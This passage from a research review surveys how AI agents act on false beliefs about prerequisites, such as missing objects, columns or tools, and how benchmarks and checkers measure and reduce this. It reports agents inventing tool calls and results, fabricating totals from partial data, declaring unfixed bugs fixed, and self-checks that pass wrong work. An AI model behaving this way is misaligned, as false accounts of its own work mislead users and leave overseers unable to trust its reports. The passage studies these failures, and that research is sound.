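- In 10 cases, the model had identified the right steps, but they failed for no reason visible in the record. The agent may have been standing at the wrong angle or distance.
- In 4 cases, the model got the preconditions wrong, for example by not recognizing that a full container had to be emptied first.

The agent couldn't find the object in 41.1 percent of all failed subgoals and was badly positioned in 32.2 percent. In another 10.2 percent, it tried to pick something up with a full hand, put something down with an empty hand or slice something without a knife. A program could catch these last errors before the attempt by checking the agent's hand, but it could not locate an object that the agent had never seen.

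### Making invalid actions impossible to write

In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026) apply the rules while the model is still writing its plan. Their neurosymbolic agent, which combines a neural network with formal rules, works in two phases.

In the first, a model that can process images explores the house and reports what it sees. A separate program maintains the record and enters an object's location only if several viewpoints support it or a physical test, such as picking the object up and putting it back, confirms it. The model's expectations can guide where the agent looks, but they don't become facts in the record.

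In the second phase, the model plans from this recorded state, ŝ, without seeing any more images. Before each action, the program works out which actions are applicable in ŝ and allows only those. After the model writes an action, the program updates ŝ with that action's effects.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The program sets the probability to zero for any token that can't continue an allowed action, then rescales the others.

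Suppose the agent has to put a wineglass in a dishwasher and is standing empty-handed at the table where the glass is. Suppose also that the model gives a probability of 70 percent to putting the glass in the dishwasher, 20 percent to grabbing it and 10 percent to walking elsewhere. Because the agent isn't holding the glass, the program sets the first probability to zero, and the other two become 67 and 33 percent. The model then can't output the action of putting the glass in the dishwasher, even if it wrongly treats the glass as already in the agent's hand.

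An allowed action may still be useless, such as walking back and forth between two rooms. The agent therefore also searches through many possible plans and favors those that an automatic estimate puts closer to the goal. Albinhassan and colleagues tested the rules and the search separately, using Qwen3.5-27B and the same recorded states:

| Planning method | VirtualHome tasks solved (%) | ALFWorld tasks solved (%) |
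|---|---|---|
| No rules enforced, no search | 61.0 | 15.4 |
| Rules enforced | 98.5 | 32.3 |
| Search | 99.0 | 29.2 |
| Rules enforced and search | 99.0 | 95.5 |

The ALFWorld test used images, so these figures aren't comparable with the text-game results above.

The first two VirtualHome results are also relevant to the missing steps in the 2024 benchmark. For these results, the prompt did describe what each action required and gave the recorded state, but the model failed 39 percent of the tasks without enforced rules. Enforcing the rules removed nearly all of these failures. The model evidently had trouble applying the rules to the state even when the prompt contained both.

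For comparison, the same model chose actions one at a time directly from images and received a message whenever an action failed. It solved 62.5 percent of VirtualHome tasks and 26.9 percent of ALFWorld tasks. In ALFWorld, it had at least one failed action in three quarters of the tasks and completed about a quarter of those. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, repeated the same request after 72 percent of its failed actions in ALFWorld. With the two-phase method, it solved 90.3 percent of the tasks.

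### When the record is wrong

With the rules enforced, most of the remaining failures came from the exploration phase. Across three model sizes, an incorrect or incomplete record caused failures in 2.3 percent of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5 percent of ALFWorld tasks. The agent had a usable record and still missed the goal in only 1 percent of ALFWorld tasks. One typical problem was that the model didn't recognize a small object, such as a fork that blended into a tabletop.

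If the record omits a fork, the planner lacks an object it needs. Recording the fork in the wrong place can be worse, because the plan may pass every check. If the record puts the fork in an open drawer when it is on the table, the rules allow the agent to take it from the drawer, because the action's preconditions hold in ŝ even though they don't hold in the house.

The agent wouldn't discover the mistake while acting, either, because it carries out the finished plan in one pass and the planner receives no feedback. To recover, the agent would have to notice the failed action, return to exploration and correct what it had recorded.

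The other household-task studies in this section avoided this problem by taking correct object information from the simulator. Albinhassan and colleagues also took each goal from the benchmark in formal notation, so their agent never had to interpret an instruction, the step at which the models in HEAL invented objects.

The rules have to match the environment as well. A planner using VirtualHome's rule for washing would approve a plan to clean a cabinet with empty hands, but the plan would fail in BEHAVIOR even if the record of the room were perfect.

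## Web and tool agents: tests in which the required item is missing

HEAL removed objects from a simulated room to see whether models would still include them in their goals. Agents that do office work can be tested in a similar way, by asking them to sort a table on a web page by a column that doesn't exist or to call a tool that isn't on their list. The page or tool list shows what is available, so an agent that proceeds as if the missing item were there contradicts what it has observed.

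### A column named "Company eye"

WorkArena is a collection of office tasks in a business software platform. Some are impossible by design, because a program made up a random two-word phrase and used it as the name of a field or column. In one task, the agent must sort a list of incidents by "Company eye" and then by "Incident state". The software has columns named "Company" and "Incident state", but none named "Company eye".

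*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent running on GPT-4o handled this task. The agent found the right page and opened the menu for choosing columns. Its available actions included messaging the user and reporting the task as infeasible. Instead, it wrote that it had to add "Company eye" and "Incident state", that it could see "Company" and "Incident state" among the options, and that it would select these. It then clicked "Company".

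The benchmark counts this as a hallucination, although the agent read the menu correctly. The agent may have assumed, without support, that "Company eye" was a garbled version of "Company". It could have found out what the user wanted by asking.

In a clearer case, the agent had to sort a catalog by "Heavy shoulder", but the page had no such header. The agent clicked an element with the comment that it was "assuming" this to be the "Heavy shoulder" header. In a third task, an agent had to order six laptops with a configuration that the shop didn't offer. It set the quantity and clicked "Order Now" without mentioning the configuration. It may have overlooked that part of the instructions, but the benchmark counts this as a hallucination too.

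### Wrong actions and hallucinated actions

Zhang and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that is unfaithful to the information in the agent's context. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Unfaithful to the instructions:** the agent pursues a goal the user didn't set, or uses commands that its instructions don't include.
- **Unfaithful to the history:** the agent repeats a completed step or ignores the result of an earlier action.
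- **Unfaithful to the observation:** the agent clicks a button that isn't on the page, or assumes it has reached a page that it hasn't.

A precondition hallucination is unfaithful to the history, the observation or both.

Hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong actions. An agent can act wrongly without hallucinating if it picks the wrong button because it doesn't know the software, plans badly, or no longer has room in its context for earlier steps it needs.

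One run in TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company where agents exchange messages with colleagues, contains both kinds of error. The agent had to tell Mike Chen and Mark Johnson that their passwords were invalid. After writing to Mike, it should have clicked a button and then typed Mark's name to open a chat with him. Instead, it tried to do both in one malformed command, which had no effect. This error was a wrong action, caused by the agent's unfamiliarity with the interface.

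The page still showed the chat with Mike, but the agent assumed it had switched to Mark's and sent Mark's password to Mike. This is precondition hallucination in the strict sense, because a message reaches Mark only if his chat is open, and the page showed that it wasn't. Zhang and colleagues point out that if Mike then replies with a new password, the agent may take it for Mark's as well and set it for both accounts.

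### Freezing a run before the risky step

Two runs of the same task can soon diverge, so it is difficult to compare how different models handle one particular moment. Zhang and colleagues got around this by freezing runs:

1. They ran agents on tasks from six existing test environments, covering websites, office software, desktop computers, customer service and programming.
2. They selected steps at which the risky situation had arisen and the context held enough evidence for the right decision.
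3. They saved everything the model had received up to that point, including the instructions, the history and the current page.
4. They gave this snapshot to each model and asked for its next thought and action.

Each failed chat switch was created from a step where an agent had moved between chats. The resulting page was replaced with the previous one, so the agent's click appeared to have done nothing.

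Another language model, o4-mini, gave each response 2 points if it was faithful, 0 if it was hallucinated, and 1 if it was unclear, for example if the agent scrolled further down to look for the missing field. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that scored 0.

The table gives this rate for seven of the 13 models, all of which now have successors. In the first column, the instructions required something that didn't exist or that the agent couldn't access. In the second, the previous action had left the page unchanged. In the third, a coding agent had just run a test whose output showed that a bug remained. The typical hallucination there was to declare the bug fixed and submit the code.

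| Model | Unachievable goal (%) | Unchanged page (%) | Unfixed bug (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 38.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.1 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.1 | 39.0 | 25.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.7 | 20.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.2 | 26.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.4 | 46.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.0 | 56.4 | 37.7 |

Small differences between models mean little here. The published percentages are consistent with about 140 snapshots for unachievable goals and 78 for unchanged pages, so a single response can change a rate by about a point. On a sample of 160 snapshots, o4-mini's scores matched those of human annotators 75.6 percent of the time, and 78.9 percent when the response was a hallucination. When the researchers ran GPT-4o three more times with some randomness in its output, its rate for unachievable goals averaged 50.2 percent, compared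 with 59.3 percent before.

The rates also include errors other than precondition hallucination, such as silently skipping an impossible instruction. A separate group of snapshots tested unsupported assumptions. In the run that inspired them, a manager asked how long some code repositories would be offline, and the agent replied "1-2 weeks", although nothing in its context gave a duration. GPT-4o made this kind of unsupported assumption or overlooked the question in 32.3 percent of those snapshots.

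### Requests for a tool the model doesn't have

Testing with a missing tool is simpler than testing with a missing column, because the model has no page to misread. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a missing-tool test to find out whether training a model to reason better makes it more likely to invent tools.

The researchers chose 296 tools, such as one that finds a restaurant's address, and wrote two requests for each. In the first test, the user names the tool, but the model's instructions list no tools. In the second, the user describes a need without naming a tool, and the model has only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. They removed requests that a model could answer from general knowledge, so the right response is always to say that the necessary tool is missing.

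One request was to use a tool called get_restaurant_address to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, replied that it had used the tool and that the address was "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The researchers then trained this model on artificial tasks that required tools, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and another called tools directly. They also tried two ways of reducing hallucination in the reasoning version. The table gives the hallucination rate in each test and the average reward on the tool tasks.

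| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool (%) | Unsuitable tool (%) | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With reasoning, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With reasoning, then trained to admit missing tools | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is associated with the reasoning step more than with reinforcement learning itself. The comparison supports this but doesn't settle it, because the version without reasoning also learned much less, as its reward shows. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how strongly each version had learned to call tools.

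Their other experiments make it less likely that practice with tools is the whole explanation. Hallucination also rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools. Reasoning versions of larger models had higher rates than the standard versions, though the differences were smaller. For Kimi K2, the rate with no tool was 1.0 percent in the standard version and 4.4 percent in the reasoning version, or about 3 and 13 of the 296 requests. With an unsuitable tool, the rates were 15.5 and 21.3 percent.

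### What counts as inventing a tool

The scoring counted more than false claims to have a missing tool. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses and was instructed to count a direct answer as a hallucination even if it never mentioned a tool. A model that makes up an address has given a false answer, but it hasn't necessarily claimed that it can look addresses up. Using the unsuitable tool also counted. If an agent calls a calculator to get the weather, its mistake is closer to a rule error about what a calculator can do, because it isn't wrong about which tools it has.

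The error types in Agent-Diff would separate some of these cases. Pysklo and colleagues use one label when an agent believes in a capability that doesn't exist and another when it claims to have taken an action that isn't in the record. Both labels fit the restaurant reply, but they don't cover an agent that only invents an address.

### A proposed mechanism, and the cost of a remedy

Yin and colleagues looked inside the model for changes that might explain the increase. They compared its internal activity before and after the mathematics training with a measure called centered kernel alignment:

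CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

K is a table of how similar the original model's internal activity is for each pair of inputs, and L is the same table for the trained model. HSIC measures how closely two such tables match. A CKA of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated.

The CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers for requests that called for a tool. The researchers suggest that reasoning training disturbs how the model processes tool requests while leaving the trained skill intact.

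A follow-up by Yin and colleagues complicates this account. In the model trained on tool tasks, early-layer CKA fell only to about 0.86–0.88, with similar drops for tool tasks and mathematics, yet the model hallucinated in nearly every test. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require large changes specific to tool requests, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no complete causal explanation.

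Telling the model not to use unlisted tools barely helped. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely, was more effective. In pairs where a tool was missing, the better response said so and the worse one invented a result. In other pairs, the better response used an available tool and the worse one refused to, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything.

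This training cut the hallucination rate when no tool was available from 90.2 to 55.8 percent, but task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues describe the trade-off as unavoidable. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two remedies tested on one small model, and later work with a different approach got much lower error rates.

### Newer models and removed tools

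In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could complete and had three strong models solve each one. They then removed the tools that every successful run had used. A task that involved a payment, for example, would lose its payment tool. This produced 1,036 tasks. Human reviewers checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7 percent had become impossible.

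Each model had instructions to judge whether the task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it wasn't. The main measure was the share of impossible tasks on which the model continued, which is a false positive rate for the precondition that the necessary tools are available. This rate averaged 23.5 percent for GPT-5.5, 54.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 73.9 percent for Qwen3.5-9B across the four source benchmarks.

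Turning on reasoning usually helped. It lowered the rate from 75.7 to 61.1 percent for the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 and from 72.4 to 57.8 percent for the 122-billion-parameter version. It raised the rate from 40.0 to 44.7 percent for the largest version, partly because the model suggested outside services instead of stopping. Yin and colleagues had found that turning on reasoning increased hallucination in the older Qwen3 models. The results may differ because Cheng and colleagues explicitly asked about feasibility, which prompted the models to use their reasoning to check the tool list.

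Using a separate model for planning helped more. When Qwen3.5-122B planned and GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, they continued on only 2.6 percent of the impossible tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a planner has to identify the capabilities a task needs before the agent acts, so it detects missing ones sooner. A low rate is useful only if the system still attempts feasible tasks.

An agent that continues without a required tool doesn't always claim to have it. In 91 of 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, the agent gave a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that some models had memorized answers from the public benchmarks. They describe these answers as correct, but for every model, their count of correct answers equals the total number of times the model wrongly continued, so it is unclear how many answers were right.

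*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarizes Anthropic's tests of its own models on requests for unavailable tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored 84.8 percent, compared with 61.8 percent for the best earlier model. Earlier models often invented tool calls and results as if a program had run, while Mythos Preview responded that the tool was unavailable and offered an alternative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5 percent, so it still failed on about one request in ten.

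Models seem to have more trouble refusing impossible programming tasks. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dasu, Kundu and Tan in which 12 models invented plausible-looking code for 60 percent of such tasks and refused 27 percent. Two thirds of the invented answers showed no sign of doubt.

### From a single step to a whole run

A frozen step gives every model the same evidence, so differences in their responses can't come from one model having reached an easier page. But the resulting rate applies only to the selected steps. Suppose an agent meets a missing field in 10 percent of its runs and hallucinates in half of those. The snapshot test would report a rate of 50 percent, although the error would occur in only 5 percent of runs, because the test doesn't measure how often the agent meets a missing field.

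The history in a snapshot also comes from another agent. The tested model might never have made the malformed click that left the wrong chat open. It might also continue the confident style of the thoughts in its context and do worse than it would in its own run.

A single step also cannot show what happens next. An agent that scrolls down to look for a missing field may then report the problem or invent the field. Clicking a nonexistent button may only produce an error that the agent can learn from, but an agent cannot take back a password it has sent to the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents on full runs.

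In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested how four agents respond when a tool fails. The agents worked with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks, each solvable by more than one route. In 2,100 runs, the researchers introduced a fault in one of the tools, for example by denying the agent permission to read a file. The agent could then retry, find another source or report that the data was unavailable. In 17.3 percent of these runs, it instead presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

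The type of fault mattered more than the choice of model. When the system denied permission, agents fabricated an answer in 15.3 percent of runs and admitted failure in 78.1 percent. When a tool returned only part of the data without reporting an error, they fabricated an answer in 38.3 percent. In one such run, an agent received half the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000 "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

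A refused request matches precondition hallucination more closely than partial data does, because the agent sees an error message showing that it doesn't have the data. When partial data looks complete, the observation itself is faulty, though the agents could sometimes have noticed the gap. Fabrication on partial data rose from 38 to 52 percent when Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning.

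An instruction never to invent a value lowered fabrication after denied permission from 15 to 6 percent but did not reduce it on partial data. The researchers also added a program that checked whether the values in an answer appeared in any tool's output or followed from it, and a second model that supervised the run. Together these lowered the overall fabrication rate to 10.8 percent, but the rate on partial data was still 32.1 percent, because a total computed from half the rows is consistent with everything the agent received.

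## AppWorld: checking prerequisites before acting and after failure

In the tests with missing columns and tools, the right response was to stop. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the agent can usually meet every requirement, but it first has to find out what the requirements are. Two methods from 2026 add checks for this. ACCORD inspects each change before the agent makes it. The Verify-Backtrack Loop checks whether a goal is feasible and, after repeated failures, looks for the cause. Both use a language model as the checker, so the check can repeat the plan's false claim.

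### Requirements that the instruction leaves out

AppWorld has nine apps for tasks such as email, shopping and payments. According to the leaderboard page *AppWorld Challenge*, an agent operates them by writing short programs that call any of 457 commands, and the apps hold records of about 100 simulated people.

One example task is to pay a roommate $20 on Venmo, a payment app, for last week's groceries. The instruction doesn't mention a login or identify the roommate. *DAEDALUS* (2026), a method for building up an agent's memory, includes a prompt that lists the unstated steps. The agent has to look up the user's password and log in, usually with an email address rather than a display name. It then has to save the returned access token and pass it to every later protected command. The prompt also advises looking at one record before filtering a list, because a guessed field name may be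 wrong.

Without such a prompt, the agent can learn these requirements only from the documentation or from errors. If it calls a protected command without a token, the app returns error 401, meaning the request was not authorized. An agent that believes it has access before seeing this error is making an unsupported assumption or doesn't know the rule. If it still claims to have access after the error, without having logged in, it contradicts the observed state.

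An agent solves a task only if the result passes all of the task's automatic tests. The normal test set has 168 tasks and the harder challenge set has 417. On the leaderboard, the best GPT-4o agent solved 30.2 percent of the challenge set. Newer models do much better. *DRACO* (2026), a study of agent training, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 solved 93.5 percent of the easier normal set.

### ACCORD: facts the agent never gathered

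*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examines what an agent knows when it performs a write, an action that changes something, such as placing an order or deleting an email. A context c_t is ready for a proposed write w if it contains the commands, values and constraints relevant to w, and w is consistent with them. A failure is "incomplete" if the necessary information never entered c_t, and "overlooked" if the information is there but w contradicts it.

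In one example, a user asks the agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the shopping cart already holds three other items. If the agent doesn't check the cart, it orders those as well. In another example, the agent has to delete a payment card from every app. It deletes the card from one and assumes that no other app has it.

Jiang and colleagues sampled 30 failed runs from each of two environments to see how common these failures were. All the runs came from a ReAct agent using GPT-5-mini.

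| Environment | Incomplete | Overlooked | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 (36.7%) | 10 (33.3%) | 9 (30.0%) |
| ALFWorld | 8 (26.7%) | 20 (66.7%) | 2 (6.7%) |

Most of the incomplete failures on AppWorld are best described as unsupported assumptions, not precondition hallucinations in the strict sense. The agent acted without checking the cart or the other apps, but nothing it had seen contradicted what it assumed.

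The failures labeled "overlooked" are closer to precondition hallucination by definition, but the labels don't show what the agent claimed. Claude Opus 4.6 chose one main cause for each AppWorld run, and "overlooked" covers any case in which the agent ignored a relevant field, filter or row. The ignored item could be a detail of the task rather than a precondition.

On ALFWorld, a script assigned failure labels based on the stage the agent had reached. If the agent saw the object it needed but never picked it up, the script labeled the failure "overlooked", whether or not the agent thought it was holding the object. If the agent never saw the object, the script labeled the failure "incomplete", even if the agent had searched sensibly and run out of steps. The 20 overlooked runs are therefore not all cases in which the agent imagined it was holding the object.

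### Checking a change before making it

ACCORD adds a second agent that checks each write. On AppWorld it works as follows:

1. The system lists in advance which commands change data. Declaring the task complete also counts as a write.
2. When the main agent proposes a write, the system pauses it and gives the second agent the instruction, the run so far and the proposed code.
3. The second agent looks for relevant evidence in the run and fills any gaps with commands that only read data.
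4. It approves or rejects the write. After a rejection, the system adds the evidence to the main agent's context, and the main agent proposes a new action.

For example, the user wants to split a $120 dinner bill equally with three friends, and the main agent is about to send $50. The second agent calculates that each share is $30 and rejects the payment.

In ALFWorld, the second agent writes a report before each action instead of giving a verdict. The report covers where the main agent is, what it is carrying, where it last saw each object and which places it hasn't visited. The second agent can check the inventory, and it has instructions to write "unknown" instead of guessing and to ignore anything the main agent merely inferred. If it follows these instructions, false claims in the main agent's thoughts stay out of the report, but ACCORD can't guarantee that it will, because the second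 agent is a language model.

The main agent also receives extra instructions to explore the environment and inspect data before relying on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by ReAct and then by ACCORD. The ALFWorld test used 109 tasks.

| Model | AppWorld normal | AppWorld challenge | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63.7 → 78.0 | 42.0 → 62.6 | 70.6 → 78.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1 → 92.3 | 73.4 → 84.2 | not tested |
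| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4 → 81.5 | 63.1 → 69.8 | 80.7 → 88.1 |

Much of the gain came from the extra instructions. With these alone, GPT-5-mini scored 60.4 percent on the challenge set, and the second agent added only 2.2 points. On the normal set, the instructions raised the score to 72.0 percent, and the second agent added 6 points.

Reconsidering an action without new evidence didn't help. Jiang and colleagues also tested Self-Refine, in which the model critiques and revises its own proposed writes. It solved 60.1 percent of the normal set and 40.1 percent of the challenge set, slightly below ReAct on both. When critiquing, the model often rejected actions because of incorrect assumptions about the environment.

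### The Verify-Backtrack Loop

ACCORD checks one action at a time, while the Verify-Backtrack Loop, which Liu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, checks the goal that the action is meant to serve. It keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top, and a ReAct agent works on the current goal.

A separate call to the same model checks this goal when it first becomes active, after a failed action and after a significant change in the environment. The check asks two questions. Does the goal serve the task, and is it feasible now? The answer to the first is "aligned", "misaligned" or "complete", and the answer to the second is "ready", "blocked" or "unknown". The system then applies these rules:

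- If the goal is complete, the system removes it from the stack and returns to the goal below, its parent.
- If the goal is misaligned, the system abandons it and returns to the parent.
- If the goal is aligned but blocked, the system puts the missing prerequisite on top of the stack, an operation called a push. The prerequisite has to be specific, and it can't be one that the model has already proposed for this goal.
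- If the goal is aligned and ready, the agent acts.
- If readiness is unknown, the agent also acts, and the system waits to see whether the action fails.

After K consecutive failures on the same goal, another model call diagnoses the cause. K was 2 in the experiments. Each of the four possible causes leads to one operation:

| Cause | Operation |
|---|---|
| A prerequisite is missing | Push the prerequisite onto the stack |
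| The task was divided into the wrong goals | Return to the parent goal |
| The failure is temporary | Try again, up to a limit of eight retries |
| The current path can't succeed | Mark it as failed and return to the parent goal |

Returning to a parent goal changes the plan but not the environment. If the agent has already sent a payment, the payment isn't reversed, and the agent has to plan from the state that follows it.

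### A shared dinner, step by step

In one AppWorld run, Qwen3.5-9B had to settle a shared dinner on Venmo by requesting the taxi fare from the user's roommates and paying Nancy for the food.

| Event | Goal stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| The agent searches the phone contacts for Nancy without a token and gets error 401 | Settle the dinner |
| The check finds the goal aligned but blocked by a missing login, and the system pushes the login | Settle the dinner; log in |
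| The agent logs in to the phone app and Venmo and receives tokens | Settle the dinner |
| The agent requests the taxi fare and pays Nancy | Empty |

The run passed all ten of the task's tests. A ReAct agent using the same model also got error 401, but then alternated between unauthorized requests, login attempts in the wrong format and searches of the documentation until it ran out of steps. It passed one test. An agent using ReflAct, which has the agent reflect on the state before each action, passed four.

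The successful run also shows the check missing a prerequisite. According to the algorithm, the model checks the whole task before the first action, and on AppWorld the prompt limits this check to a missing login. The run's single push came after the error, so the initial check must have returned "ready" or "unknown", either of which lets the agent proceed without logging in.

In another run, the agent had to request $13 from Stacy. After two searches failed because of incorrect parameters, the model diagnosed the problem as a wrong division of the task. The system returned to the parent goal, and the agent sent the correct request. The ReflAct agent sent Stacy $13 instead of requesting it. That command worked without an error, so a check that runs only after failures would not have run.

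### Results, ablations and cost

Liu and colleagues compared the full method with ReAct and with versions that lacked either the readiness check or the diagnosis. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Version | AppWorld normal | AppWorld challenge | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 17.26 | 8.63 | 81.34 | 33.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Full method | 35.71 | 30.70 | 87.31 | 47.39 |
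| Qwen3.5-9B | No readiness check | 35.12 | 28.06 | 76.12 | 40.28 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No diagnosis | 34.52 | 28.54 | 79.85 | 41.23 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 48.81 | 30.22 | 85.07 | 50.71 |
| GPT-4o | Full method | 50.00 | 31.65 | 94.78 | 57.35 |
| GPT-4o | No readiness check | 44.05 | 29.50 | 93.28 | 53.08 |
| GPT-4o | No diagnosis | 39.29 | 26.62 | 82.84 | 48.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ReAct | 60.12 | 56.12 | 84.33 | 57.82 |
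| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Full method | 66.07 | 59.95 | 94.78 | 71.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No readiness check | 61.90 | 52.52 | 87.31 | 62.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | No diagnosis | 64.88 | 51.56 | 81.34 | 69.19 |

The largest gains over ReAct were 22.07 percentage points on AppWorld and 14.21 on ScienceWorld, both with Qwen3.5-9B, and 10.45 on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2. With GPT-4o, the AppWorld gains were only two tasks on the normal set and six on the challenge set.

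In 11 of the 24 comparisons, removing one part made the agent perform worse than ReAct. A goal stack can therefore hurt performance if the agent can't manage it well. Without diagnosis, for instance, an agent that wrongly judges a goal ready can keep taking actions toward it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the readiness check and diagnosis complement each other. Most of the results fit this conclusion, but those for Qwen3.5-9B on AppWorld, where the gains were largest, do not. On the normal set, ReAct solved 29 tasks and the full method solved 60, while the method solved 59 without the readiness check and 58 without diagnosis. Either part alone seems to have been enough for nearly all of the gain, or the gain came from something the versions shared.

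The system's short summaries of completed and failed goals may have helped, because the agents' history on AppWorld has a length limit, but no test removed only the summaries. The prompt for the readiness check may also have helped, since it draws attention to logins, a very common requirement in AppWorld. The ReAct agent also had instructions about logins, but no separate step for checking them.

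The extra model calls increase token use. The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's token use in thousands, first with ReAct and then with the full method.

| Test set | Per attempt | Per solved task |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld normal | 138.9 → 221.5 | 804.8 → 620.2 |
| AppWorld challenge | 223.3 → 448.5 | 2,587.5 → 1,460.9 |
| ALFWorld | 63.1 → 67.1 | 77.6 → 76.9 |
| ScienceWorld | 66.6 → 162.5 | 200.7 → 342.9 |

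The method roughly doubled the cost per attempt on the challenge set, but it solved enough additional tasks that the cost per solved task fell. On ScienceWorld, the cost per solved task rose by about 70 percent.

### When the same model judges readiness

The planners that enforce formal rules in household simulators check each action against a recorded state. The Verify-Backtrack Loop has no such rules and relies on the model's judgment. If the agent writes that it has logged in when it hasn't, the model call that checks readiness receives that claim as part of the run's history and may return "ready" because of it. The agent then acts on a false claim that appears to have been independently confirmed.

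An error from the environment prompts the model to check again, as in the dinner task. But if the action fails silently, nothing prompts a new check. If the action succeeds but does the wrong thing, such as sending money instead of requesting it, the change in the environment prompts a check only after the money has been sent, and the same model makes the judgment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken judgments can corrupt the goal stack.

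The paper reports success rates, costs and the frequency of each stack operation, but not how often the readiness check wrongly judges that prerequisites are met. The system pushed a prerequisite onto the stack in 33.9 to 93.5 percent of AppWorld runs, depending on the model and test set. Those figures don't show how many pushes were necessary or how many unmet prerequisites the check missed.

For logins, at least, a program could measure the rate. At each check, it would record whether the agent had a valid token for the app it needed, then count the "ready" verdicts among the cases without one. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a related check, in which the agent predicts the result of each action and stops its planned sequence if the observation doesn't match. Two students labelled 300 pairs of predictions and observations from each benchmark, and an automatic text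 comparison agreed with all their ALFWorld labels. However, matching an observation to a prediction is easier than judging readiness, because the result is already available.

An "unknown" verdict should also reduce false positives, because it lets the model avoid claiming that a goal is ready. But the released program often uses a shorter format with only 1 for ready and 0 for not ready. The AppWorld prompt allows 0 only if the model can name a specific missing prerequisite, so an uncertain model has to answer 1.

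### How well models check their own work

Early results on self-checking were poor. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had a language model write and then check plans for stacking blocks. The model accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans, a false positive rate of 84 percent, and rejected only one of 55 valid plans.

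Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by changing how the model checked. Their prompt contains the formal definition of every action. For each step of the plan, the model must look up and verify the preconditions, then write out the resulting state. If it finds an error, it writes a new plan, up to ten times. The table shows the effect of progressively simplifying the prompt, using Gemini 1.5 Pro on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks. About 56 percent of the first plans were correct.

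| Instructions for the check | Correct plans at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| Action definitions and the three-part check of each step | 79.5 |
| The three-part check without action definitions | 74.4 |
| Only told to verify each action | 64.0 |
| Only told to evaluate the plan by reasoning through it | 57.5 |

Asking the model in general terms to check the plan barely helped, but having it check the preconditions one by one helped a great deal. Even then, its most common error was still accepting a wrong plan, and it very rarely rejected a correct one. The setting is also easier than AppWorld because the model has the complete starting state and all the rules.

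Agents that can run tests still miss many of their own errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. The agents checked their first complete solution in nearly every run but detected only 61 percent of the wrong solutions. Solutions were wrong 93 percent of the time when a check found an error, but correct only 52 percent of the time when it found none, so a reported error is much better evidence than a pass.

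The *DRACO* study found the same leniency on AppWorld tasks. A version of Qwen3.6-27B judged runs of the model being trained, using criteria such as whether the agent had approved only eligible payment requests. It passed 30.4 percent of the items that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed 1.3 percent of those that GPT-5.4 passed. These figures measure agreement with a stronger model, which can also be wrong.

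### Looking for evidence against an action

ACCORD's instructions also lean towards approval, because the second agent has to approve an action if it can't determine whether the action is correct. Heo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* that a check should instead look for evidence that the action is wrong. Suppose an agent has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the amount and the guest list and still miss a message in which one guest cancelled.

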